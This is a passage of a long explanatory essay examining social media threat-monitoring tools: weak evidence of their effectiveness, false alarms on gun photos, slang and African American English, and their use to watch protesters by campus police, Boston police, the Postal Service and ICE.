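Vendors say their products prevent harm. Navigate360 says its software helps schools identify students in distress and "act before issues escalate". On the product page for Linewize's *Monitor*, a competing service, a school official describes a mother's gratitude after an alert led a social worker to call about her suicidal daughter. There is no reason to doubt the story, but the official does not say whether the girl had written anything in public. A vendor's count of children "spotted" also does not show how many of them were in danger, or how many a teacher or friend had already noticed.

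In 2019, lawyers at the Brennan Center wrote that there was no proof the tools worked "aside from anecdotes promoted by the companies". Gaggle and Social Sentinel responded that many schools don't want to release details of the shooting plots they have uncovered (Education Week, 2019). That is plausible, since the plotters would often be minors, but a district could publish the number of confirmed plots without any details, and the alerts that schools and colleges have released so far are not encouraging. The companies also pointed to rising demand as a sign of value, but demand shows only that schools are worried.

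Burke and Bloss (2020) found no evidence for the claims of the monitoring companies or of the schools that hire them. *A Scoping Review of Technology to Support Social Media Monitoring* (Bedell, Thulin and Stilwell, 2025) still listed "efficacy issues" among the software's limitations. As of 2026, there appears to be no published controlled study of a commercial scanner of public posts, or of the tools that police use in Boston or Henrico County.

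### A partly randomized test in Chicago

The closest thing to a controlled study concerns a program that Chicago's public schools ran from 2015 to 2018. According to the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Connect & Redirect to Respect* (2019), district analysts searched students' public profiles for keywords and looked at text and images together for signs of gang conflict or weapons. A staff member then met the student and offered services such as mentoring. If a weapon or a serious risk was involved, officers from a special police team joined in, said they were not there to make an arrest, and tried to talk the student out of retaliating.

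The Crime Lab compared about 16 high schools that had the program with 15 that did not. The district had picked five of the participating schools itself, and a random draw decided most of the rest. The main outcome was how many students became victims of gunfire anywhere in the city. In the second year after the program began, the rate was almost 30 percent lower in participating schools (5.9 per 1,000 students) than in the others (8.3 per 1,000). The gap was similar in the third year. But if the program had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about 13 percent of the time (p = 0.13), so the Crime Lab rightly calls the result suggestive.

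The evidence on discipline is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. Out-of-school suspensions were 58 percent lower in the second year (p = 0.016). However, one purpose of the program was to have staff talk to students instead of suspending them, so suspensions could fall even if students behaved the same way. Misconduct also fell, but participating schools had recorded fewer incidents in the year before they joined (0.57 per student, against 0.92 in the comparison schools). The Crime Lab adjusted for students' past records, but this may not remove every difference between the schools. Arrests did not change.

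Monitoring in Chicago mostly identified students who were already known to schools or police, although one argument for it is that it finds students who "fly under the radar". Of the 349 students whom analysts identified through social media, 42 percent had been arrested before, compared with 27 percent of those whom staff referred in the usual way and 5 percent of everyone else. The students identified through social media had also been suspended more often, and about 85 percent of them were Black, compared with 47 percent of the students who received no intervention.

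The study tested the searches and the support together, so its results can't be attributed to either one alone. Offering the same mentoring to students whom teachers were worried about might have worked as well. Schools outside the program also monitored students. Three-quarters of the school staff whom the Crime Lab interviewed said their schools already looked at students' social media informally, which would make any real effect of the program harder to detect. Human analysts looking for gang disputes in a particular set of schools also have an easier task than software looking for a mass shooter among everyone who lives nearby. Chicago evidently thought the idea worth continuing, since the district hired an outside company, SST, for up to $161,400 over 13 months, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago Public Schools is monitoring students’ social media for ‘worrisome behavior’* (2022).

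### Tips from people who know the author

Most schools learn about threats from people who report them. Moore and colleagues interviewed 62 officials from schools, police forces and government agencies, and most said they heard of threats directly from a student, parent or staff member, or through an anonymous tip line. Often someone sent in a screenshot. In a national survey in fall 2022, 87 percent of teachers said students who knew of a threat would be likely to tell a teacher, while 31 percent mentioned a tip line.

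Frisco, a district near Dallas, received more than 600 tips through a reporting app in part of one school year, according to Government Technology's *Texas Schools Turn to Anonymous Reporting Apps for Security*. Many were probably about bullying, because the app is partly for reporting it. Clear Creek's 27 tips are a more direct comparison with monitoring, because that district had also tried Social Sentinel.

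A classmate can see a private Snapchat story and usually knows whether its author owns a gun or is always joking, which rereading the post cannot reveal. But some people falsely accuse a student of planning a shooting, and some parents are uneasy about going to the authorities, so they repost the threat to warn others, which makes the original harder to trace. Students also need reminders that the tip line exists. *More Schools Are Using Anonymous Tip Lines to Thwart Violence* (Blad, 2018) describes an Oklahoma high school that asks for tips over the intercom after every lockdown drill. A large number of tips, like a large number of alerts, does not prove that attacks were prevented.

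Public posts can still be useful after a tip, because a student whom a friend has reported is much more likely to be dangerous than the average person whose posts are scanned in a town-wide search. But ASIS International's *In an Age of Cyberbullying and Exploitation* cites Secret Service data from 2025 showing that only 15 percent of schools check a student's public posts in every threat assessment, a structured inquiry by a trained team into whether someone who made a threat intends to carry it out and can do so.

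To find out whether scanning adds anything to tips, a district would have to record who or what first found each confirmed threat and how much time that gained. Counting attacks would not work because planned attacks on schools are too rare. Even for shootings in Chicago, which are far more common, data on nearly 45,000 students and more than 200 shootings were not enough to confirm a 30 percent reduction.

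Suppose a district confirms 30 serious threats from tips over a few years, and its scanner independently flagged 3 of them, plus 2 serious threats that nobody reported. The scanner caught 10 percent of the reported threats and added 2 that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. If the two methods are independent, the total number of serious threats is about 30 × 5 / 3 = 50, which means that both methods missed about 18. The true number is probably higher, since public posts are easier for both classmates and software to see. A district with both a tip line and a scanner could do this calculation from its own records.

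## Why do posts about hunting, sport shooting and slang get flagged as threats?

Some attackers post pictures of guns before they act, so developers have a reason to train software on those pictures. But hunters, competitive shooters and collectors post very similar pictures far more often.

*Predicting Potential School Shooters from Social Media Posts* (Cedeno, Liang and Islam, 2023) describes an early system whose design shows how the errors arise. The researchers collected 146 pictures that school shooters and other mass shooters had posted. Many of the school shooters had shared images of guns, knives, blood or dead animals. The harmless examples were 500 random photographs from a general Flickr collection. Two people wrote five captions for each of the attackers' pictures, such as "Two guns laying over a blue sheet".

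A captioning model, trained on the pictures and their captions, describes each new picture in a sentence. The system adds this sentence to the text of the post and passes both to BERT, an older language model, which labels the post "concerning" or "benign". The researchers had trained BERT separately on 465 texts by attackers, such as "im going to be a professional school shooter", and 328 ordinary tweets, such as one about relaxing to music.

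### Learning to recognize guns

Because of how the researchers chose the pictures, these examples probably teach the software to recognize guns rather than dangerous people, though the researchers did not test for this. If, for example, 70 percent of the attackers' pictures and 1 percent of the Flickr photographs showed a gun, a program that called every gun picture a threat would catch 102 of the attackers' 146 pictures and wrongly flag 5 of the 500 from Flickr. It would sort 92 percent of the collection correctly, but it would also flag nearly every picture from a shooting club.

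The text half of the system has a similar weakness. If words like "rifle" are common in attackers' posts and rare in random tweets, BERT can learn to associate them with danger. The system then treats any post whose caption mentions a gun as more concerning, whoever took the picture. A deer hunter's photograph may be especially likely to cause a false positive because it combines a gun with a dead animal.

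In a test on 163 texts, BERT flagged about 70 of the 81 written by attackers and about 8 of the 82 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 10 percent. The harmless texts were random tweets, not posts about guns. The paper gives no error rate for the combined system, only a single demonstration on a post from the account of a gunman in a Canadian bank robbery. The post's hashtags included "#forest", "#shooting" and "#freedomseeds" (slang for bullets). The captioning model generated the caption "on and gun blue in are the 's are the lying" for the picture.

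The system labeled this post concerning, with a score of 0.58. In the paper's text examples, lower scores are more concerning, and "I'm going to kill everyone here" scored 0.11. On that scale, 0.58 is slightly nearer the harmless end, so either the cutoff was above the midpoint or the combined system used a different scale. The label was right about the man, but nothing in the hashtags distinguishes him from someone who spent an afternoon shooting at targets in the woods.

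Cedeno and colleagues acknowledge that posts about hunting, competitive shooting and marketing may produce more false positives. They expect a high false-positive rate but accept it because one successful prediction could save many lives. They also want a future version to scan posts in real time and alert the authorities. The paper does not discuss privacy or account for the harm of a false alert, which could be considerable if the alert goes straight to the police.

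One remedy is to add thousands of hunting and shooting-range pictures to the harmless examples used in training, so that the software has to rely on something other than the gun. Commercial vendors may already do this, and a small prototype from 2023 is a poor guide to their current products. To show whether their software mistakes such pictures for threats, vendors could test it on them and publish the share it flags.

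Even with better examples, the subject of a post reveals little about its author. In *Gun Culture in Fringe Social Media*, Tahmasbi, Chug and colleagues (2024) collected more than 4.4 million posts made in 2022 on the weapons board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. The discussions about guns were most often about manufacturers, but they also covered law, maintenance, hunting and marksmanship. The man who murdered 10 people in a Buffalo grocery store in 2022 had used the same board to discuss, learn about and buy firearms. Software that looks for talk about guns would flag him and everyone else who discussed them there.

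### Lawful gun pictures in one county

As a rough estimate, a scanner might have to dismiss thousands of lawful gun pictures a year in a single county. Tahmasbi and colleagues cite a figure of 42 percent for American households that owned guns in 2018. At that rate, a county of 100,000 people and 40,000 households would have 16,800 households with guns. If one in ten of them publicly posted five gun pictures a year, the county would produce 8,400 lawful gun pictures annually.

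Suppose also that once a decade, a resident posts a gun picture as part of a real threat. Over the same decade, residents would post 84,000 lawful gun pictures. Software that correctly dismissed 99 percent of those would still flag 840, or 84 a year. It would also keep flagging the same people, because all the pictures come from only 1,680 households.

Only the ownership figure comes from data, and it is several years old. The other assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would put the ratio anywhere from 8,400 to 840,000. The estimate of one real threat per decade is deliberately high. The Secret Service's two studies of school violence cover 108 attacks and plots nationwide, and the country has about 3,400 times as many people as this county. The studies omit some cases, as well as threats against other places, but the true number for an average county is probably much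 lower than one per decade.

### Songs, quizzes and jokes

Words set off false alarms, as pictures do. Besides the spear gun and the basketball "shooting clinic", Social Sentinel flagged a line from a 2010 pop song that compares airplanes to "shooting stars", according to the Pulitzer Center (2022). In Brazosport, a vape shop manager set off an alert by posting a common Facebook quiz, Education Week found. The software also flagged five tweets in one month by the teenager whose mock threat against a sitcom character had reached officials in her former school district in Katy, Texas. In one tweet, she joked about killing her father because he had made a racist joke, BuzzFeed News reported.

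A current language model could probably dismiss the song lyric easily. The joke about the father is harder because, taken literally, it is a threat to kill an identifiable person. A friend would know she didn't mean it, but a stranger has to infer this from her tone and perhaps her other posts.

### The Lacey Township suspensions

A parent's complaint set off the case of two high school seniors in Lacey Township, New Jersey, so better software would not have helped them. In March 2018, a few weeks after the Parkland shooting, the students went to a private shooting range at the weekend and posted photographs of legally owned guns on Snapchat. The ACLU's *Students suspended for posting gun photos on Snapchat file free-speech suit* (2019) quotes the captions as "hot stuff" and "If there's ever a zombie apocalypse, you know where to go." Neither post mentioned the school, and only people connected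 with the students could see them.

On Monday, another parent told the school that their child was nervous about coming in after seeing the picture. Snapchat had deleted the photographs before administrators heard about them. The school gave both students a three-day in-school suspension and a Saturday detention, according to the ACLU of New Jersey's *Conroy & H.S. v. Lacey Township School District* (2019).

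Accounts of what happened next differ. Amanda Buron, a family friend, told the fact-checking website Snopes that the suspension was for five days, and that the district vacated it and cleared the students' records after a gun-rights group threatened legal action. Buron also said the district first cited its gun policy and later a "substantial disruption" at school. The superintendent, Craig Wigley, told parents the district had not disciplined any student under its policy on unlawful firearms, which does not rule out punishment on other grounds. Snopes could not confirm the details.

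Parents packed a school board meeting to protest. Around the same time, the district deleted a handbook rule that seemed to bar students from handling guns even away from school, according to New Jersey 101.5's *ACLU sues NJ school that suspended kids for gun Snapchat posts*. Officials said they had planned the change before the threat of a lawsuit.

The two students, Cody Conroy and a plaintiff identified as H.S., sued the district in federal court in April 2019. They wanted a statement in their records that the punishment had violated their rights, an order against disciplining students for protected speech outside school, and new school policies. The ACLU of New Jersey lists the case as closed but gives no outcome.

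Alexander Shalom, one of the students' lawyers, pointed out that the school never called the police. The punishment also suggests that officials did not consider the students dangerous, since an in-school suspension keeps a student in the building. Officials apparently punished them because the post had alarmed someone. Whether or not the Constitution allows this, it is a bad sign for automated monitoring. A scanner limited to public posts could not have seen these photographs, but it could send similar ones to similar officials every week, including many that had not worried anybody.

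### Whose posts get misread

People who write in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, may face more false alerts than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on automated moderation, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to two times more likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive. Another team trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found racial bias in all of them.

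The people who label the training examples cause part of the problem. When Sap and colleagues told labelers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the labelers became significantly less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. In a later study, labelers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

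In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a popular open model, and found that it scored text in African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than text in standard American English. Its scores for "identity hate" were 8.8 times higher. Ghimire argues that the greater harm comes from the cutoff people choose. A school that applies the same cutoff to everyone will flag posts in African American English more often, even if nobody there intends to treat students differently. The gap in alerts could be smaller or much larger than 1.8 times, depending on how many harmless posts score close to the cutoff.

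This evidence is indirect, because a toxic post is usually rude rather than threatening. But if a threat scanner flagged 2 percent of harmless posts in African American English and 1 percent of other harmless posts, people who write in the dialect would get twice as many false alerts per harmless post. If real threats were equally rare and equally easy to detect in both groups, an alert about one of their posts would be about half as likely to be correct.

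Researchers continue to study dialect bias in newer language models. Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that AI makes "covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect". *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares bias based on how a person writes with bias based on a profile stating who the person is. This distinction matters because a monitoring vendor can remove names and race from its data, but the dialect remains in the post. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) concerns a different failure. An assistant that summarizes flagged posts might change their meaning by "correcting" the dialect before an official reads them.

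#### Guns and hand signs in Chicago

People who know a neighborhood can also read a picture differently from people who don't. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2022) had four people label 1,851 tweets that contained pictures. The tweets came from 173 users, most of them young and Black, connected with a 17-year-old Chicago gang member who died in 2014. A local violence-prevention group chose two of the labelers, both Black Chicagoans, for their knowledge of the area. The other two were social work students with special training, one Black and one white.

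The students labeled 2.9 and 4.8 percent of the tweets as aggressive, compared with 13.4 and 20.3 percent for the local experts. In about 95 percent of the disagreements over aggression, the experts saw it and the students did not. Part of the gap comes from hand signs. The experts knew that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows membership while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect for the gang, a difference the students were likely to miss.

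Outsiders made the opposite mistake too. When the groups disagreed about drug use in a picture that showed a joint, the students were almost always the ones who labeled the tweet as drug use. They also sometimes misunderstood "asl", which meant "as hell" in these tweets. The experts, by contrast, immediately recognized a drawing of several faces as portraits of local rappers who had been killed.

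The two students disagreed about aggression in 5.7 percent of all tweets, but in about 37 percent of the 164 tweets that showed a handgun. The experts disagreed on a quarter of those 164.

Nobody compared the labels with later violence, so the study cannot show who was right. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts were cautious because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew, while the students may have wanted to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. Police officers are also often outsiders, but they have different training and motives, so they may instead see threats that aren't there. The choice of labelers matters for software such as the system proposed in *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018), which is designed to detect aggression in Chicago tweets with images. In the two experts' combined labels, 23.6 percent of the tweets were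 aggressive, compared with 6.7 percent in the students' labels. A program trained on the experts' labels could therefore flag about three and a half times as many tweets as one trained on the students'.

A post can mislead even when the gun in it is correctly identified. Forrest Stuart, a Stanford sociologist who did fieldwork in Chicago, describes a man he calls Tevin, who borrowed a pistol and posted photographs of himself with it over a week so that people would think he had it for longer than he did (Stanford News, 2019). Stuart argues that some aggressive posts are attempts to avoid violence, and that most challenges on social media never lead to violence offline. Yet he says the Chicago police and the FBI were adding people to gang databases solely because of what they posted.

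Most of the students whom the Chicago schools' own program identified through social media were Black. The program looked for gang conflict, and many of these students already had arrest records, so their share alone does not show that analysts misread their posts. To measure misreading, someone would have to compare how often harmless posts by Black students and by other students led to an intervention.

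### When a gun picture is a warning

Some gun pictures are real warnings, such as the photographs that the student in Greenville shared before the shooting at his school, so an official who ignored them all would sometimes miss one. RAND describes another form of threat, in which an image of someone with a gun appears with a message telling others not to come to school on a certain date. Most such threats are false, but some are cries for help.

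Another case from 2018, in Nutley, New Jersey, was harder to judge than the one in Lacey Township. A student shared an Instagram post of a shooting range with the song "Pumped Up Kicks", whose lyrics are about kids outrunning a gun. He had also made a video-game version of his school where players could shoot people. Police arrested him and charged him with causing public alarm, New Jersey 101.5 reported.

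Ten days after the Parkland school shooting, a high school junior in Huntsville, Arkansas, posted a photograph of himself in a trench coat. He deleted it after someone commented "School shooter meme", then posted another in which he held a gun, with the caption "Nothing bad was intended." Students and teachers were afraid to come to school the following Monday, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Huntsville School District Settles Free Speech Lawsuit with Expelled Student*. The school board expelled him for a year but let him take courses online. The district later paid $42,665 to settle his lawsuit without admitting wrongdoing, and the one-year exclusion stood, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Arkansas school settles lawsuit over student's expulsion for photo with gun*.

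Reading the caption is the simplest way to separate such cases, but captions can mislead. A joke about zombies makes the Lacey photographs easy to dismiss. However, the bank robber's hashtags looked like a hobbyist's, and the Huntsville student's school remained worried despite his reassurance.

A stricter rule would require the post to name a target and a date. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the county's lawful gun pictures comes with a joke or hoax that names both. Over ten years, the rule would cut the number of harmless pictures flagged from 84,000 to about 8, and it would still catch the one real threat if that post also named both. An official could reasonably investigate those nine posts, though most would still be false alarms, like the Florida boy's picture with a BB gun.

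This rule would miss most attackers. Of the 18 school attackers in the Secret Service study whose posts were worrying, only one shared his plan. A scanner that ignores gun pictures that don't identify a target would raise few false alerts about hunters, but it would also ignore most of the posts that people point to after an attack.

A person's history could help with the remaining cases. Someone who has posted deer pictures every November for ten years is less worrying than someone whose first gun picture follows a series of threats against classmates. But to learn this history, an official has to read the person's older posts or ask people who know them, and nearly everyone checked this way would be a lawful gun owner. A new hunter would have no reassuring history, and Tevin's photographs would have been falsely reassuring.

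## How does threat monitoring come to cover protest and political criticism?

Police forces and universities have repeatedly monitored protesters with software sold for finding threats. This is function creep, the use of a system for purposes other than the one that justified it. It takes very little effort because a scanner works the same way whether its list of terms contains "kill" or "march", so an official who wants to follow a demonstration only has to add its hashtag.

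Vague goals make it easier for threat monitoring to cover protest and political criticism. Many agencies monitor social media for "situational awareness", which means knowing what is going on around their staff and buildings. A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) text, reposted as *New Privacy Impact Assessment from Homeland Security* (2019), gives both situational awareness and spotting threats as reasons for Customs and Border Protection to monitor public posts. Unlike a criminal investigation, which ends when police charge or clear a suspect, monitoring for situational awareness has no suspect and no natural end. A protest is nearly always relevant to it, because any crowd could block a road or an entrance.

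An agency that looks for threats against its own staff has another reason to collect criticism. People who threaten an agency are usually angry with it, so analysts can justify collecting angry posts in general. But most angry people don't make threats, and the agency they are criticizing decides which of them look dangerous.

### Geofeedia and the Boston police

Geofeedia, a CIA-funded service that let police search posts by place and keyword, was the first tool to cause a public scandal. In October 2015, campus police at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) asked the State Bureau of Investigation, a Geofeedia customer, to monitor protesters on both sides of the abortion debate. The bureau tracked "#feminist", "#studentsforlife" and "#unc", according to the Pulitzer Center's *Tracked* (2022), part of the Dallas Morning News investigation of Social Sentinel. The last hashtag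 would bring up posts about almost anything at the university.

In 2016, the ACLU of Northern California disclosed that police had used Geofeedia to monitor Black Lives Matter demonstrators in Ferguson, Missouri. Twitter, Facebook and Instagram soon suspended or limited Geofeedia's access to their posts, and a month later it laid off more than half its staff. The restrictions hurt the company's business, but its customers still wanted the service. UNC looked for a replacement and signed a contract with Social Sentinel that November for $24,500 a year.

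Boston's police had also used Geofeedia. The ACLU of Massachusetts obtained records of their searches from 2014 to 2016 and reported in 2018 that the keywords included "#MuslimLivesMatter" and "ummah", an Arabic word for community. The hashtag had spread in February 2015, after a man murdered three Muslim students in Chapel Hill, so a search for it would mostly have found people mourning the victims or protesting the killings. The Boston Regional Intelligence Center, the city's fusion center, ran the searches. The Brennan Center says the same office had written reports labeling antiwar protesters as domestic extremists.

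### Campus police and Social Sentinel

Social Sentinel presented itself as the answer to these abuses. Gary Margolis, its co-founder, told a 2017 webinar that the company had shared the ACLU's concerns since 2015 and that "targeting and surveilling individuals or groups is not OK." But in August 2015, an employee privately told the police chief at North Carolina State University that he could now upload a list of Twitter authors to follow. The chief replied that this would help with threat assessment cases, which is a legitimate use, but the feature contradicted the company's public claim that customers could not use the service to watch individuals.

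The company's representatives also told several universities that the service could help with "mitigating" and "forestalling" protests, and they sent at least four universities a paper on using social media to gather intelligence about campus crowds. The paper said that alerts during an event could reveal "leaders or agitators who may want a confrontation with law enforcement". It named Michigan State University as a school that had used the service to monitor protests.

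The best-documented case is Kennesaw State University. Emails show that its police used Social Sentinel on protesters at least three times in 2017: before a US senator's town hall, during protests against President Trump's ban on travelers from several Muslim-majority countries, and during demonstrations against the university's former head. Before the town hall, a criminal intelligence analyst named Brandy White entered details of demonstrators and protest groups on her supervisors' instructions, and the police tracked them online for days. A police briefing about the event singled out Marisa Pyle, a 19-year-old activist who studied at a different college and did not know she was being watched. A job description for intelligence analysts that year listed monitoring Social Sentinel for "crime, civil unrest, protests" among their daily duties.

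At UNC, a Social Sentinel employee entered keywords in 2018 to find posts about protests against a Confederate statue on campus. The records UNC released, which may be incomplete, show the service being used only to monitor protests. In 2020, the chancellor and the former campus police chief both said they knew of no case in which the service had helped prevent violence.

The evidence about a third university, North Carolina A&T, is weaker, because emails show that an official approved keywords for monitoring but not that anyone read the results. After a cheerleader said that her coaches had mishandled her rape complaint, a Social Sentinel employee suggested a long list of keywords related to the resulting protests, and the university's social media manager replied, "Yes, please add these in." Todd Simmons, an associate vice chancellor, denied that the university had monitored the demonstrations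 and called the employee's email an attempt to sell the university an extra feature, the Local+ List. The reporters found no sign that the feature cost more.

J.P. Guilbault, Navigate360's chief executive, said that the service cannot monitor protests and that "the word protest is not even in our engines." But Nicole Shaw, the police chief at North Central Texas College, which was still a customer in 2022, said of her college's monitoring, "Protests, that's one of the buzzwords." Guilbault's statement may be true of the company's own phrase library, but the Local+ List let customers add their own terms. He declined to discuss anything that happened before Navigate360 bought Social Sentinel.

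It is impossible to say how common protest monitoring was, because only two of the 37 colleges known to have used the service, Oregon State and the University of Connecticut, released their Local+ Lists. Only a handful of cases are documented. None of the colleges that answered the reporters had rules written specifically for the tool, so little would have stopped other colleges from using it to monitor protests.

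### The Postal Service and the 2024 election

Police have also monitored right-wing protesters. In April 2021, Yahoo News revealed that the US Postal Inspection Service, the Postal Service's police force, had an Internet Covert Operations Program. Its analysts were collecting posts from right-wing accounts on Parler and Telegram about demonstrations planned for March 20. The analysts wrote in their bulletin that they had no intelligence to suggest the threats were legitimate.

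The demonstrations came ten weeks after the attack on the US Capitol, so police had good reason to worry about political violence. It is less clear why postal inspectors needed to monitor them. Inspectors could legitimately have used the tool to search for threats against letter carriers or post offices. But in 2022, the Postal Service's inspector general concluded that some of the program's searches between February and April 2021 had exceeded its legal authority, and that the search terms had no connection with the mail.

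Another problem is that analysts who have to produce a report when nothing has happened tend to fill it with whatever is available. The Boston center's reports on the November 2024 election opened with a statement that the center had "no information or intelligence to indicate a specific, credible threat" to the election, then passed on material such as a report from Tennessee about someone who had tried to fly an armed drone into an energy facility. A police force might reasonably want to know about a new method of attack, but the Brennan Center found that much of the material had little to do with Boston and no bearing on the safety of people there.

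A lawyer for the Boston police also told the Brennan Center that analysts might check a person's social media more often if that person is promoting a public event. Someone who organizes a lawful rally can therefore get extra police attention, although organizers are also the people most likely to publish its time and route. The center where the analysts work keeps no central record of what they do, so neither its critics nor its managers can count how often this happens.

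### ICE and "negative references"

The largest documented program belongs to ICE, the federal immigration agency, and it predates Trump's second term. Baio reports in *ICE plans to monitor social media for threats and negative comments* that the agency sought companies for a new contract in November 2024, while Joe Biden was still president. The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You’re Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025) reports that a nearly identical request in 2020 led to a $5.5 million contract with the company Barbaricum.

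In a statement of objectives, ICE said that threats against its leaders, staff and buildings had increased over two years and had led to attacks on its facilities and employees' homes. It wanted a contractor to watch for threats to at least 12 senior leaders, as well as to its other staff and its facilities. The contractor also had to look for "disruptions" to the agency's operations, a word that could cover a peaceful protest outside a detention center.

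The contractor would send a report every day, even if there was nothing to report. The document lists the statistics these reports should include. The first is the "total number of negative references to ICE found in social media", followed by the numbers of threats against leaders, employees and facilities.

Counting criticism can be harmless, and companies and government press offices do it routinely. ICE could also argue that a sudden rise in hostile posts about one of its buildings is an early warning of trouble there. But ICE's count goes to the Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by ICE employees and now also threats against them. The contractor that counts the criticism must also identify people who make threats, find their homes and workplaces, and look for signs that they are capable of violence. One such sign is "postings depicting weapons", so a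 deer hunter who posted pictures of his rifle and wrote something furious about ICE would look more dangerous than a neighbor who wrote the same words but posted no such pictures.

Under the document, contractors may read only public material and may not contact the people who posted it. These limits control how contractors obtain posts, but don't prevent the collection of opinions as well as threats.

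In September 2025, ICE gave the monitoring work to Amivero, a small Virginia company, under an order worth up to $8.19 million over three years. According to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026), 16 companies bid, and federal data list an average of 15 full-time staff. The final instructions, from May 2025, called for monitoring "all social media activities" in real time on nine platforms. If each of the 15 people read 500 posts a day, they would read 7,500 in total. Zignal Labs, which sells a monitoring platform to another part of ICE, claims to process more than 8 billion posts a day. At that scale, staff would read fewer than one post in a million, selected by software.

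In December 2026, the Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at Berkeley published an investigation based on these instructions and on a privacy assessment ICE had approved in August 2025. The assessment says ICE will not directly notify people whose posts it collects. It also says ICE's tools search for "threat-based keywords", which would be an important restriction. But such a search seems unlikely to produce a full count of negative references, because most criticism contains no threatening words. ICE may have narrowed the task after May, or the contractor may count only the criticism that its threat searches find.

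ICE has also sought a contractor to search social media for people it wants to deport (ICE, *Performance Work Statement*, 2025). This work is separate from the monitoring of threats against the agency.

### From a flagged post to a visit

A Wall Street Journal investigation in August 2026 reported that contractors compile files on people who attract the agency's attention. The files can include a person's name, birth date, employer, Social Security number and vehicle records. If the person posts anonymously, DHS can order the platform to identify them. The department has sent social media companies hundreds of subpoenas for this purpose, according to Journal figures quoted in Talking Points Memo's *REVEALED*.

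The government has withdrawn some subpoenas after they were challenged. DHS demanded the details of 11 Reddit accounts that had posted "content critical of federal actions". Reddit decided that the First Amendment protected the posts and objected, and DHS withdrew all 11 demands. The Journal also found ten people who had fought attempts to identify them. Judges upheld four grand jury subpoenas, the government dropped three cases, and three were undecided. Nobody had been charged in the four cases the government won. A judge who upholds a grand jury subpoena allows prosecutors to gather evidence but does not decide whether the post was a threat.

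These ten people may not be typical, because someone who has made a serious threat is probably less likely to go to court over it. Raw Story's *ICE builds round-the-clock hunt to unmask online accounts saying 'naughty' things* (2026) notes that prosecutors have won convictions over some posts. But the civil rights lawyer Lauren Regan, who has represented several people investigated over their posts, said none of the cases she had seen came close to a true threat, which in US law is a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence.

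In June 2026, two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a New York content creator, while she was working at a polling site. They gave her a written warning about a post that named Jonathan Ross, the agent who had fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, and asked her to sign the warning and delete the post. Maxwell reports that Gonyea refused, and that DHS later accused her of posting Ross's home address, which she denies. Naming an officer who has killed someone is ordinary news reporting, but publishing an officer's address can endanger a family. Gonyea has asked for the government's evidence, and had reportedly not been charged by December.

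That same month, agents went to the home of David Streever, also from New York, and then found him while he was traveling. He had sent a critical but non-threatening email to Todd Lyons, the acting head of ICE, and he has since sued. His case suggests that the office receiving the scanner's reports has a very broad idea of what deserves a visit. It isn't evidence about the software itself, because a scanner of public posts could not have found a private email.

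### Are threats against ICE rising?

DHS justifies the program by saying that since Trump returned to office, assaults on officers have risen by 1,300 percent, vehicle attacks by 3,200 percent and death threats by 8,000 percent. It also says that it investigates only credible threats, and calls any claim that it is trying to suppress free speech "categorically FALSE".

An increase of 8,000 percent means 81 times as many death threats as before. That could be a rise from 1 to 81 or from 100 to 8,100, which would require very different responses. DHS declined to give reporters the annual count behind the percentage, YAC News reports.

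According to a court declaration, the Office of Professional Responsibility investigated at least 131 incidents of threats and doxxing (publishing someone's personal details) between January 2025 and March 2026. Even if all 131 had been death threats, an 81-fold increase would imply fewer than two in an earlier period of the same length. The true total may be much higher, since the office may not investigate every threat and other agencies handle some of them, but in that case DHS could easily publish the total.

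In *ICE Is Monitoring and Tracking Dissenters on Social Media*, Patel and Ruppert examined the four examples ICE gave in a press release about the 8,000 percent figure. They thought one, a TikTok video in Spanish, could conceivably be a death threat. Another user promised to follow and record officers, and agreed with a commenter who hoped the country would go back to hanging "traitors". The other two examples were voicemails. One caller hoped people would publish the details of every ICE officer. The other wished an officer's children would be deported by mistake and mentioned what happened to the Nazis after World War II.

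Patel and Ruppert, who work at the Brennan Center and oppose the program, presume that these were the government's best examples. That may be unfair, because an agency might hold back its most serious cases while it investigates them. Still, two of the four messages came by telephone, so social media monitoring would not have found them.

ICE faces real danger. In September 2025, a gunman fired on its Dallas field office and killed two detainees. The available evidence supports looking for threats against ICE staff, and such threats may well have increased. It does not support counting negative references, because an increase in threats is no reason to record posts that contain none. DHS officials have also stretched the meaning of "violence". Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, applied the word to revealing agents' identities and filming them at work. If DHS counts such acts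 as attacks, its figures will rise whenever more people film agents.

### Britain's online intelligence team

Britain has also decided to monitor social media for signs of unrest, and it had stronger evidence that monitoring was needed. In the summer of 2024, a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, and false claims online about his identity helped set off riots in many towns. Crowds attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers. In July 2025, The Telegraph reported that the government was setting up a National Internet Intelligence Investigations team to monitor social media and advise local police forces.

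The newspaper said that the team would look for anti-migrant sentiment, and Chris Philp, the opposition's spokesman on home affairs, accused the government of trying to police opinions. American critics of ICE, mostly on the left, make a similar complaint. British police have somewhat more reason to read such posts, because stirring up racial hatred is a crime in Britain, while the First Amendment protects most hateful speech in the United States. But saying that immigration is too high is legal in Britain too. Looking for plans to attack a hotel is a far narrower task than measuring how people feel about migrants.

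### When police need notice of a protest

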